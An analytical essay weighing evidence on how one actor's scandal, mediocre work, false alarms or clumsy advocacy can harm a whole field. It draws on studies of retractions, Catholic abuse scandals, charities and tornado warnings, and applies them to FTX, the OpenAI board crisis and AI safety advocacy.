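Reputational damage harms other people in the same field, who may have had no part in the mistake, whereas a programme like Scared Straight mostly harms its own participants when it backfires. 80,000 Hours describes three ways a field's reputation can suffer: outsiders may treat a scandal as typical of the whole field, mediocre work may lower their opinion of it, or somebody's odd habits may turn a dull failure into an entertaining story. Its main example is the collapse of FTX, which it calls "a huge setback" for the reputation of every area Sam Bankman-Fried associated himself with. It doesn't explain how to estimate the size of that setback.

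### How one person's conduct costs others

A scandal hurts people besides the offender only if several things happen. People who matter to the field, such as donors, recruits or officials, must hear about it and connect the offender with the field. They must also either conclude that others in the field behave the same way or worry about being seen with them. Finally, they must withhold something they would otherwise have given, without anyone else making up the difference. A hostile newspaper column shows that its writer has made the connection, but that writer might not have given the field anything anyway.

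Mediocre work can damage a field's reputation by lowering the average quality of its research. 80,000 Hours suggests that a CV listing five papers in top journals can look better than one listing the same five plus ten that no journal would take. Suppose a small field has five papers worth 9 out of 10 and somebody adds ten worth 4. The total value rises from 45 to 85, while the average falls from 9 to less than 6. A reader who uses the best papers loses nothing and may gain a little. But a promising graduate student who judges the field by a typical paper may go elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours adds that in a new field any paper could be the first one the student sees. The extra papers do net harm only if the loss of good people outweighs what the papers contribute.

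Personal oddity damages a cause's reputation only when combined with a failure. 80,000 Hours gives the hypothetical example of a founder who is very fond of My Little Pony, which has nothing to do with why the project failed but makes it a better story. For the oddity to harm the cause, the story must reach people who would not have heard about an ordinary failure, and they must hold it against the cause as well as the founder. Oddity probably makes the most difference to medium-sized failures, because a tiny project may get no coverage whatever its founder's hobbies, and a huge fraud gets plenty anyway.

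80,000 Hours warns against giving these risks too much weight. For instance, it thinks work that has passed peer review at a respected journal is probably safe to publish.

### What happens to a fraud's neighbours

The most careful measurements come from biomedical research. In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues studied 1,104 retracted papers to see what happened to other scientists' papers on the same topics. They found about 60,000 such papers with an algorithm that relies heavily on keywords assigned by professional indexers, and left out any that shared an author with the retracted paper. For comparison, they used about 110,000 papers from the same journals and periods.

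After a retraction, scientists cited the related papers about 6 per cent less than the comparison papers, and the gap widened for years with no sign of recovery. The retracted papers themselves lost 69 per cent of their citations. The smaller losses add up because each retraction affects about 60 related papers. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the average field lost 75 citations, about as many as one of its more successful papers would receive.

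Neighbours lost citations when a paper was retracted for fraud that also gave people a reason to distrust the work. When a retracted paper's results were plainly unusable, its neighbours lost nearly 8 per cent of their citations if the cause was deliberate deception, but none on average if it was an honest mistake. They also lost none when the findings still stood, as in most retractions for plagiarism or duplicate publication.

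A drop in citations does harm only if scientists abandon promising work to protect their own standing. If a fraud reveals that a line of research leads nowhere, they ought to leave it. Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs of harm by comparing university scientists with company scientists, who presumably worry less about what academics think of them. Both groups turned away from the retracted papers to the same degree. But university scientists also cited the neighbouring papers about 5 per cent less, while company scientists cited them almost as much as before. This suggests that university scientists avoided the neighbouring papers at least partly to protect their status, although the researchers could not tell from the data how much this mattered.

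For example, in 2005 the stem cell scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and his colleagues claimed to have isolated stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but within a year the paper had to be withdrawn amid findings of fraud. South Korea cut investment in stem cell research for five years, and some researchers left the field. In 2007 a group at Harvard showed that some of the Korean team's lesser claims had been useful after all.

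Funding and new publications matter more than citations to anyone trying to build a field. The paper estimates that new publications fell by about 27 per cent relative to comparison fields, and that money from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, fell by about 74 per cent. The direction of the funding result is easier to believe than its size, because the measure counted a grant only if it led to a related paper within a few years. Anything that reduced the number of papers would therefore also make the funding look smaller. These "fields" were also tiny, averaging four or five related papers a year.

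Another result bears on 80,000 Hours' belief that young fields are fragile. Azoulay and colleagues called a field "hot" if an unusually large share of its papers had appeared in the few years before the retraction. Neighbours in hot fields lost about 14 per cent of their citations, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere. Much of the AI safety literature is recent, so the field would probably count as hot. However, a hot topic in biomedicine belongs to a discipline already accepted as legitimate, and scientists may leave one simply because they can easily move to another.

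### Churches and charities

Donors and volunteers more closely resemble the people an altruistic movement depends on. For *Losing my religion* (2015), Bottan and Perez-Truglia collected data on 3,024 local scandals over sexual abuse by Catholic clergy in the United States between 1980 and 2010. They recorded when and where each accusation became public, then tracked religious participation and charitable giving in the surrounding zip code. The abuse had usually happened decades earlier, which helps separate the effects of the news from those of the abuse.

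A scandal reduced religious participation in the zip code where it occurred by 3 per cent, equivalent to about 9 per cent of local Catholics. Charitable giving fell by 1.3 per cent. Neither had returned to its earlier level more than ten years later. Some Catholics joined other denominations at first but later ended up with no religious affiliation.

A parish suffered about as much when the accused priest had only moved there as when the alleged abuse had happened there. Parishioners therefore suffered even when neither they nor their parish had anything to do with the abuse. But the effects were small in adjacent zip codes, and there were none in the next ring of zip codes, even though all of these parishes belonged to the same church.

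The design can't show how much the whole church suffered. It compares places that had a scandal with places that did not, or not yet, so it would miss a loss of trust that affected every parish in the country equally. The retraction study would likewise miss a general loss of faith in medical research.

The losses were local, but Bottan and Perez-Truglia's estimates imply that they could total as much as $2.36 billion a year in donations, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. By comparison, the church has paid about $3 billion in judgments and settlements over several decades. Belief in God and in an afterlife did not fall measurably, so people apparently withdrew from the institution without changing their minds about its central claims. Similarly, people could accept that advanced AI is dangerous but want nothing to do with AI safety organisations.

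Studies of charities have less consistent results. Donors usually can't check what a charity achieved, even after giving. *Collective reputations*, a paper on American charities, argues that donors often judge a charity by what they know of similar ones nearby. If so, the scandal over Greg Mortenson, the author of *Three Cups of Tea*, and his charity could hurt other charities doing similar work.

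The Oxfam scandal was a chance to check whether misconduct at one charity also harms others. In February 2018 the British press reported that Oxfam staff had paid for sex while working in Haiti after the earthquake. Over the next six months Oxfam lost as many regular donors as it normally loses in a year, according to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018). Devpolicy (2018), an Australian site on aid, measured Australians' trust in their country's aid charities before and after the scandal. It surveyed more than 1,000 people in late 2017 and another 500 just after the height of the scandal. Trust fell by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

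The survey rules out a collapse in trust but not a moderate fall. If answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, a true fall of nearly half a point would be compatible with the result. The survey also measured trust rather than donations, in a country whose charities had not been involved. In Britain, The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* reported declines in trust and giving across charities, but several scandals had happened close together and there was no unaffected group for comparison.

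### When others gain from a scandal

Donors who leave a disgraced charity can give their money to another one instead. In *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, Xu (2022) used media coverage to identify large blows to charities' reputations, and the wording of mission statements to find charities with similar aims. After these blows, donations to the similar charities rose. Xu concludes that bad publicity for one charity does not harm the rest.

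Even if that conclusion about the other charities is correct, the cause they share can still lose money. Suppose a scandal costs a charity £100. Donors move £60 of it to similar charities, but the bad publicity leads other donors to cut their gifts to those charities by £40. The similar charities are £20 better off and the cause is £80 worse off. This still fits poorly with the warning that a failure will hurt innocent people in the same field, because the similar charities gain.

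Daniel Hungerman's *Substitution and Stigma* roughly estimates that the Catholic scandals also generated more than $3 billion in donations to other faiths. Baptist churches gained significantly, but the Episcopal Church, which has much more in common with Catholicism, did not. One explanation is that this similarity attracted departing Catholics but also made the Episcopal Church share the stigma, and the two effects cancelled out. That would still conflict with Xu's finding, unless donors compare charities by mission and churches by something else. Bottan and Perez-Truglia also found some extra giving to non-Catholic charities, but not nearly enough to make up the loss.

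Experiments on protest movements show that a disreputable group can directly help others in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, published by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg in 2022, reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in all. Participants expressed more support for a moderate group when the same movement also contained a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when the other group only had radical aims. The moderate group's description stayed the same, but it seemed less extreme beside a group that used radical tactics, so participants identified with it more.

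This kind of contrast works only if the audience can tell the groups apart. The experimenters made this easy by describing two separate factions. In laboratory tests of trust, a betrayal lowered trust in other people with the same group label as the betrayer. A journalist who knows only the label "effective altruism" would apply it to Bankman-Fried, a malaria charity and a machine learning researcher. The faction experiments are also weak evidence about the effects of a fraud, because they measured what people said they supported after reading a description, and the radicals in them were open about their methods.

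Protest groups that demand an end to AI development may make quieter organisations look reasonable. People who fear for the field's reputation should consider that possibility as well as the risk of embarrassment.

### Dull work and odd habits

There is much less evidence that mediocre work or personal eccentricity damages a cause. The nearest thing to a test of the argument about averages is research on Charity Navigator, which rates American charities. Grant and Potoski (2015) studied 3,413 charities from 1993 to 2008 and found that the site created a collective reputation among charities doing similar work in the same region by displaying their peers' ratings alongside their own. *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities* (Potoski and Grant, 2013), an earlier presentation of the research, reported that these reputations affected how much the charities could raise.

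Donors sometimes judge a group by its members' average quality, at least when a website shows their scores side by side. Nobody publishes a comparable table for AI safety organisations. A mediocre paper might still put off a student who reads it, but the retraction study gives some reason to doubt this. In that study, retractions for honest mistakes did not harm related papers on average, even though a paper retracted for such a mistake is worse than a mediocre one.

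The best available evidence on whether a founder's eccentricity does harm is about publicity. *Spreading the News*, a study of fraud at American nonprofits, found that donations to an organisation fell after it disclosed a diversion of its assets, and fell further when the press covered it. This suggests that coverage adds to the damage. It doesn't show that eccentricity brings more coverage, or that the extra coverage hurts anyone but the organisation.

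FTX provides little evidence here either. Reporters took a great interest in the Bahamas penthouse that Bankman-Fried shared with colleagues, but the disappearance of billions of dollars of customers' money would have been front-page news wherever he lived. The fear that a scandal will count against a whole field has far better support than the other two, but that support applies mainly to deliberate wrongdoing, which doesn't fit well in a list of accidents. Advice to avoid embarrassing conduct, unpolished work and unusual hobbies goes well beyond that evidence.

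### FTX

When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, effective altruism lost a major donor and its reputation suffered. Many accounts of the damage do not distinguish the two. The FTX Future Fund had promised well over $100 million to projects on the long-term future. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Those projects would have lost the money even if Bankman-Fried had gone bankrupt honestly and the movement's reputation had not suffered.

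The scandal met most of the conditions for one offender to damage the reputation of a whole field. Bankman-Fried had publicly presented his fortune as an exercise in earning to give, prominent people in the movement had praised him, and the offence was deliberate. Hornsey, Mangan and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *The moral disillusionment model of organisational transgressions*, that charities may be judged more harshly than companies for the same offence. This is a particular problem for a movement whose appeal is that it takes ethics seriously. But fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange is not evidence about whether bed nets prevent malaria or whether advanced AI is dangerous. In that respect it resembles the plagiarism cases, where the findings survived and neighbouring work did not suffer. The fraud is evidence about the movement's judgement of people, which matters to donors who rely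 on that judgement.

In December 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, surveyed people inside it. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen slightly but remained positive on average. Around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the community, its leaders or the organisations that support it. Most still trusted those organisations, but more than 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

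The survey took place within weeks of the collapse, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. It probably understates the reaction, because people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill it in. Lower satisfaction also doesn't show that members left.

Surveys before the collapse suggested that no more than a few per cent of American adults knew what effective altruism was. Most of the public therefore couldn't blame the movement or become disillusioned with it, because they had never heard of it. But the movement depends on a small number of rich donors, students at selective universities and people in government. These groups are much more likely to have followed the story, and a national poll would include hardly any of them.

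Growth figures from the following year are difficult to interpret. With less money for conferences, outreach and grants, the movement would have slowed down even if its reputation had been untouched. For AI safety, the figures are also distorted in the other direction, because public interest in AI rose enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. In the autumn of 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the British government held an international summit on AI safety, so a lasting stigma had evidently not shut the subject out of government. Nobody can know whether AI safety would have done better still without FTX, and the surge of interest could have hidden quite a large loss.

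If the Catholic scandals are a guide, the damage from FTX would persist for a decade among people close to the offender and barely register further away. That would be consistent with the December 2022 survey's findings inside the movement and with continued government interest outside it. But this is a guess, and the comparison is flawed because closeness in the Catholic case was a matter of zip codes, while anyone with a search engine can connect an AI safety organisation to FTX.

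### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave almost no details. Within days nearly all of the company's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned in less than a week. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and both lost their seats.

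Many commentators treated the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as a failure of effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an investor whose firm had backed OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' attachment to the movement. The board would not say what Altman had done, so people supplied their own explanations. Effective altruism was a convenient one because it was already notorious from FTX and known for its fear of AI. OpenAI later commissioned a law firm to review the events. According to the company's summary in March 2024, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

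If that is right, people blamed the cause for a decision that was not made on its behalf. The first steps in the chain would still apply, because outsiders can attribute a failure to a field that had nothing to do with it. 80,000 Hours' advice to avoid mistakes gives little protection against this. Fuller communication or a board whose members had less in common might have protected the cause, although confidentiality and legal risk could have limited what any board was able to say.

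The easiest loss to observe is the two board seats. This was serious for anyone who hoped that the board would restrain the company, but it followed from losing a struggle for control. Directors with no connection to effective altruism would probably also have lost their seats if they had tried the same thing and failed. The episode would count as reputational damage only if it had harmed someone else, such as a safety researcher whom another company then declined to put on its board. Such cases may exist, but there would be little evidence of them because companies don't announce whom they decided not to appoint.

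### Attacks on influence in Washington

The political attacks began before the board crisis. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder closely associated with effective altruism, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics quoted in the coverage said the network was steering policymakers to focus on speculative catastrophes rather than present harms, and towards policies that might benefit the leading AI companies.

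None of 80,000 Hours' three routes describes this case very well, since no project had failed, no work was conspicuously mediocre and nobody's hobbies were at issue. The network attracted scrutiny because it had succeeded in placing people in influential positions. FTX gave the network's opponents useful material, as 80,000 Hours' remarks on fields in conflict with other groups would predict, but reporters and rivals would have been interested in a privately funded network of congressional staff anyway. A group can reduce this risk by disclosing its funding and by keeping its influence small, though only disclosure has no obvious drawback.

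Criticism is a poor measure of damage to a cause, as one appointment shows. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, objected to the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, the researcher who doubted that accidental harms are usually large. They feared that his links to effective altruism could compromise the objectivity of the agency, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. In April the government named him the institute's head of AI safety, so the objections didn't lead to a loss of influence as far as this appointment went.

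The case doesn't show that such attacks are harmless, because Christiano had unusually strong technical credentials. A weaker candidate with the same associations might have lost the job. Officials may also have passed over other people without anyone reporting it. Appointments are public but most rejections aren't, so the visible record tends to make the damage look smaller than it is. Press coverage tends to have the opposite effect.

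Hostility from powerful people does not always reduce public trust, either. In 2025, after the Trump administration began a broad campaign against nonprofits it regarded as promoting a "woke" agenda, 57 per cent of Americans still trusted nonprofits to do what is right, more than trusted any other kind of institution in the survey, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Trust in nonprofits holds strong despite political attacks*. That figure covers food banks and hospitals as well as campaigners, and general goodwill is little use to an AI policy group whose access depends on a few dozen officials. Such a group could learn more by recording which offices stop returning its calls, and when, than from a national poll.

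## Poisoning the well for later efforts

Poisoning the well may affect only the people a project approached, such as a few dozen donors, the officials in one department, the parents at a school or the supporters of a political party. They then turn away the next group with a similar request. A scandal, by contrast, can turn people against a field even if they never dealt with the offender. Even when the field's general reputation is intact, later efforts may fail if the officials who have stopped listening are the only ones who can change the rules.

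### Donors and parents

80,000 Hours gives the example of a naive fundraiser who puts off rich donors with a half-considered plan. The harm depends largely on how long the donors remember. Suppose there are 20 donors who each normally accept 50 per cent of meeting requests, and the naive pitch lowers that to 40 per cent. If five similar projects approach all 20 donors while the bad impression lasts, they get 40 meetings in total instead of 50. If the impression fades after the first of these projects, they lose only two meetings.

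The donors may also be right to be more reluctant. If their objections apply to any version of the idea, they have learned something useful from the pitch, and later fundraisers lose only money they should not have had. The pitch does harm when donors blame the idea for the presenter's faults. Rich people hear many bad pitches, so they may be quite good at telling a bad presenter from a bad idea.

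Asya Bergal, who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's list, gave the example of outreach to high-school pupils. She thought that if a large project to introduce them to effective altruism went badly, it would be much harder to get parents to agree to the next one. Parents could keep the next organisation out even if pupils were still interested. They would also be worried about their children's welfare, which a better-argued presentation would not address. This makes Bergal's example more convincing than the one about donors, though both are hypothetical.

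### An early approach to the British government

Around 2014, a team from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's founding organisations, drew up hundreds of policy options and held more than a dozen meetings with British politicians, advisers and civil servants. The policymakers set aside the vast majority of the proposals without further investigation. Many would have cost the government money. Shelters against global catastrophes seemed too weird, more immigration was too unpopular, and special interests could have blocked minimum sizes for pig crates.

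One of two ideas about dangerous technology that got a closer look was an international panel on biotechnological risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Steve Stedman, a former United Nations official, had already discussed such a panel with more than fifty experts. He found no senior figure willing to champion it and no agreement among scientists for it to report, so he returned the rest of his funding. Biologists also had less reason than climate scientists to raise an alarm, because doing so would probably lead to restrictions on their own work.

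The other idea was a parliamentary committee inquiry into unprecedented technological risks. Such committees mostly summarise what their witnesses tell them, and hardly anyone had yet worked out what a government should do about these risks. The team concluded that both proposals were premature.

The team fared better with the government than the warnings would suggest. Its members were newcomers, and most of the many ideas they brought were unusable, but they found it easier than expected to get meetings. Several departments circulated the team's report on technological risk, and the team was invited to contribute a chapter to the Government Chief Scientist's annual report. Officials accepted more readily than expected that there was a problem, but the conversation then moved on to specific responses, where the team had the least to say. The team expected to get access again once it had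 better proposals.

The account is weak evidence that the visits did no harm, because the visitors wrote it themselves. An official who had decided never to see them again would have had no reason to tell them. But the British government later hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, so any bad impression did not make the subject unwelcome for long.

The team may have done little damage because it asked privately and gave up when officials refused. Officials often turn down impractical suggestions. An official who publicly backed a proposal and was embarrassed when it failed would have much more reason to avoid the next group.

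### False alarms

Advocates can also lose an audience by raising a false alarm. The best evidence concerns American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. It estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

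Casualty figures are only an indirect sign of how people respond to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents within a month of a warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or any other precaution. But a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. About 65 per cent rated their frequency at one or two out of ten, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false.

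This is puzzling, because people who ignore warnings after too many false alarms should have noticed the false alarms. They may be reacting to a pattern they can't describe, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects sheltering. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result.

A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual rate of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act.

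Researchers even disagree about how to read a single experiment. At the University of Washington, participants repeatedly decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, described the result as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against the effect, because slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. Participants did follow the advice more, and made better decisions, when the forecast included a probability.

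False alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive, but far less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Staying silent has drawbacks too. Simmons and Sutter's estimates implied that the National Weather Service could not save lives by warning less often to avoid false alarms, or by warning more often. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes how observers later judged a 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to have been justified even though no major eruption followed, while failures to warn of eruptions elsewhere drew criticism for years.

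All of this research concerns sources that lose credibility through their own false alarms. A false alarm poisons the well only if it also makes people distrust a different group. Something similar happened in AI, though with promises rather than warnings. In the 1950s and 1960s, some leading researchers predicted that machines would match human abilities within a generation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that the field had not delivered, and most British universities lost their AI funding. This also hurt researchers who had never made such predictions. But Lighthill criticized the research itself too, so the missed forecasts were only part of the reason for the cuts.

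It is much harder to tell whether missed forecasts of AI catastrophe have made people less willing to listen. A tornado warning covers a particular place and expires within hours, so people can check whether it was right. Most warnings about AI concern disasters that some future system could cause and give no date, so nobody can declare them false. Sceptics may grow tired of them anyway, but it would be hard to measure that effect without first deciding which warnings had failed.

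Forecasters who name a year run a greater risk. The tornado research suggests they should give probabilities and explain their reasoning. Many of Trainor and colleagues' respondents distinguished unjustified warnings from those that were reasonable even though no tornado came. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise advises agencies to be open with the public to limit scepticism and build trust.

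### When a cause acquires a party

Early advocates might also make an issue partisan, which would close off half of the political system to later advocates. Michael Aird's *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* includes this danger both in his own list and in one he quotes from Bergal. Once supporting a policy marks someone as a member of one party, politicians in the other party have a reason to refuse even a careful advocate with a good proposal.

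Climate change is the usual example. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that about half of both American Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

Signals about where a party stands, known as party cues, can produce such a gap even when voters know little about the policy. Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman reported in 2018 that Democrats and Republicans both favoured climate policies that their own party backed and rated the same policies lower when the other party backed them. This held for cap-and-trade, which Americans associate with Democrats, and for a carbon tax designed to appeal to conservatives.

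Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and concluded that Republican voters became sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to prominent Democrats. Democratic politicians who spoke up about the climate appeared in the news more often than Republican sceptics did, and Republican scepticism rose as coverage of these Democrats increased. If they are right, a well-known politician's support can turn the other party's voters against a cause.

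Climate advocates may not have been able to keep their issue from becoming partisan. Their policies threatened large industries that paid for organised opposition, and the two parties were moving apart on many other issues. An AI safety group could recruit allies from both parties and still see its issue become partisan because of events beyond its control.

AI had not divided American voters in the same way by 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

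The parties differed more over whom to trust. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Many respondents were probably giving their opinion of the Trump administration. Even so, voters who agree that AI needs rules could split over a bill once they know who is behind it.

Polling in 2026 showed widespread dislike of AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. That figure covers all voters, so it doesn't show whether opinion had split by party. The article also cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Party cues could still shape views on that risk, because people tend to rely on their party most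 when they haven't given an issue much thought.

Politicians and campaigners were sending mixed partisan cues. In February 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction, met Senator Bernie Sanders, who has made opposition to unaccountable billionaires central to his politics. His support could bring in voters on the left and, if AI becomes a partisan issue as climate change did, put off some on the right. But the left was not obviously friendly to the movement. A former Biden administration official told Politico that effective altruists look left-wing to Silicon Valley, while on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". Such hostility is a different problem for the movement from having a single party adopt its cause.

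AI companies and their investors can also make AI a partisan issue. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. If it spends that money mostly against one party's candidates, the parties could divide over AI even if safety advocates act carefully.

### Campaigns to slow AI

The clearest version of the argument for AI came from a 2023 dispute about funding. Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an organisation that supported AI safety projects, had announced a scheme to let a network of more than 50 funders read the same applications. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied that a harmful project would eventually find a funder if it applied to enough of them. In her experience, a substantial fraction of the rejected applications in this area, though far from all, seemed harmful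 in expectation.

One participant in the discussion that followed applied this worry to campaigns to slow AI down. The participant thought safety standards and controls on computing power were promising if experts worked them out rigorously and the demands were specific, achievable and verifiable. But the participant warned that broad campaigns with vague demands could cause controversy or opposition and so damage "later, better efforts". There was a lot to lose, the participant thought, because the expert projects were on track to be quite good.

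Another participant asked how much later these better efforts would come. The critic thought there might be only months left to get a moratorium, in which case funders should worry less about downside risks and accept weaker projects.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the later campaign would come in time. Suppose an early campaign has a 2 per cent chance of winning a useful law, but reduces a better campaign's chance from 20 per cent to 17 per cent. If the better campaign is certain to happen in time, the early one gains two percentage points and loses three. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it will, the expected loss falls to one and a half points, and the early campaign is worth running.

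There was still time for new campaigns more than three years later, so a deadline of a few months was too pessimistic. That supports the case for patience in 2023 but doesn't show that the vague campaigns did any damage.

A demand to slow AI can also be specific. *AI pause debate 2023* (2023), a collection of EA Forum posts, includes a proposal for conditional pauses, which would take effect only if AI systems showed agreed danger signs. The objection to vague demands is much weaker against such a proposal. In the same collection, Holly Elmore, who later founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, argued for taking AI safety to the public.

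In *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), an interview for 80,000 Hours' podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein said he did not think that promising to slow companies down was a strong or winning political position. He preferred to slow AI by forcing it to be better. His doubt does not imply that such a campaign would poison the well, since a campaign can lose without making the next one harder.

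The commentator Anton Leicht has made that claim more recently. According to Transformer, he regards experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation as AI safety's best assets, and fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, answered that Congress will address AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. McCoy's reply does not depend on how soon dangerous AI arrives. If other groups will campaign on AI anyway, the public will be exposed to campaigning even if safety advocates stay away.

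The fear of guilt by association became more concrete in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The man arrested for the attack had reportedly posted messages in PauseAI's public online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Some social media users applauded it, but their comments are weak evidence of how legislators will treat the next person who talks to them about slowing AI.

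### Why an audience may recover

Audiences change as people leave. Britain had five prime ministers between the outreach of 2014 and the AI summit of 2023, and many officials from the early meetings must have changed jobs by then. Parents lose interest in what a school allows once their children leave. Turnover helps less where an institution has written its objection into a rule, or where departing staff warn their successors. It helps least with major donors, who may control the same fortune for decades, and with political parties, which can keep a position long after the politicians who adopted it have left.

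New events can also make an old impression irrelevant. British funding for AI recovered about ten years after Lighthill's report, when the government launched a large computing programme in response to competition from Japan. In 2023, ChatGPT made many officials want to hear about AI, whatever they had thought of the people who had come to talk to them about it before.

People don't remember every slight. A donor who turned down a naive fundraiser three years ago may not recall the project's name. The effects of serious wrongs last longer, and local giving stayed down for more than a decade after the Catholic scandals, but a weak pitch is hardly comparable.

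In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and exposed them to legal liability. AI companies and investors had fought it bitterly. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

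The controversy over SB 1047 did not prevent SB 53 from becoming law. It may even have helped, because Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing the first bill, and Wiener drew on their report for the second. However, SB 53 required much less, and nobody can know whether a stronger law would have passed if SB 1047 had never been introduced.

### Approaching the same audience twice

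In a proper test, researchers would pick some donors or officials at random to receive a clumsy request from one organisation, and leave a comparable group alone. Some months later, a different organisation would make the same competent request to everybody, and the researchers would compare how many in each group agreed. If the same organisation made both requests, the test would measure only whether people hold an organisation's own mistakes against it.

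None of the research on false alarms meets these conditions. The tornado studies did not assign false alarms at random, and the experiment on icy roads did not test whether bad advice from one source made people distrust another.

In a 1975 persuasion experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked some people on a university campus for a very large favour, which they refused, and then for a small one. When the same person made both requests, more than half agreed to the small favour, compared with about a third of those who heard only the small request. When a different person made the small request after the refusal, only about a tenth agreed.

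The drop from a third to a tenth is consistent with a poisoned well, but each group had fewer than 20 people, so it could easily be due to chance. The second request also came moments after the first, and the first was excessive rather than incompetent, so the experiment can't show whether an official would hold a poor briefing against a different organisation months later.

Advocates could run a better trial without deliberately giving anyone a bad briefing. An organisation that wants to visit more legislators than it has time for, as ControlAI might, could choose at random whom to see first. A second organisation could then ask both the visited and unvisited legislators for a meeting. If an earlier visit cut acceptances from 50 to 25 per cent, about 60 legislators in each group would usually be enough to detect it. If it cut them only to 40 per cent, the trial would need nearly 400 in each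 group, which is more than the House of Commons could supply with its 650 members.

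## Information hazards

Besides alienating their audience, advocates can do harm when someone acts on their message in a way they never wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out to catalogue such risks in *Information Hazards* (2011). He considered only true information, since many of the ways false information does harm are obvious.

Bostrom distinguishes information hazards partly by what is communicated. Specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint, are a data hazard. A general idea can be hazardous without the details because a capable developer can work them out. Sometimes a rival needs only a demonstration that the thing is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the details are already public, because public debate about a society's worst weaknesses can help someone who wants to do damage find an effective option among countless others.

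Repeating a published blueprint can pose an attention hazard even though anybody could have looked it up, because people don't look up things they have never thought of. Withholding the details doesn't help if the harm comes from mentioning the subject, and a clumsy attempt to suppress it can make matters worse. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

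He did not try to establish how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He accepted that studying existential risks could do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that on balance it reduces them.

80,000 Hours thinks newcomers are especially prone to this mistake, partly because they can't tell which facts are sensitive. A newcomer who learns that some technology could be used as a catastrophic weapon may also instinctively raise the alarm, hoping that public pressure will make policymakers develop countermeasures. But the publicity may reach people who want the weapon. The instinct is sound in most other causes, such as air pollution, where campaigners don't have to worry that publicity will give anyone the idea of causing the harm.

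### Warnings that reached al-Qaeda

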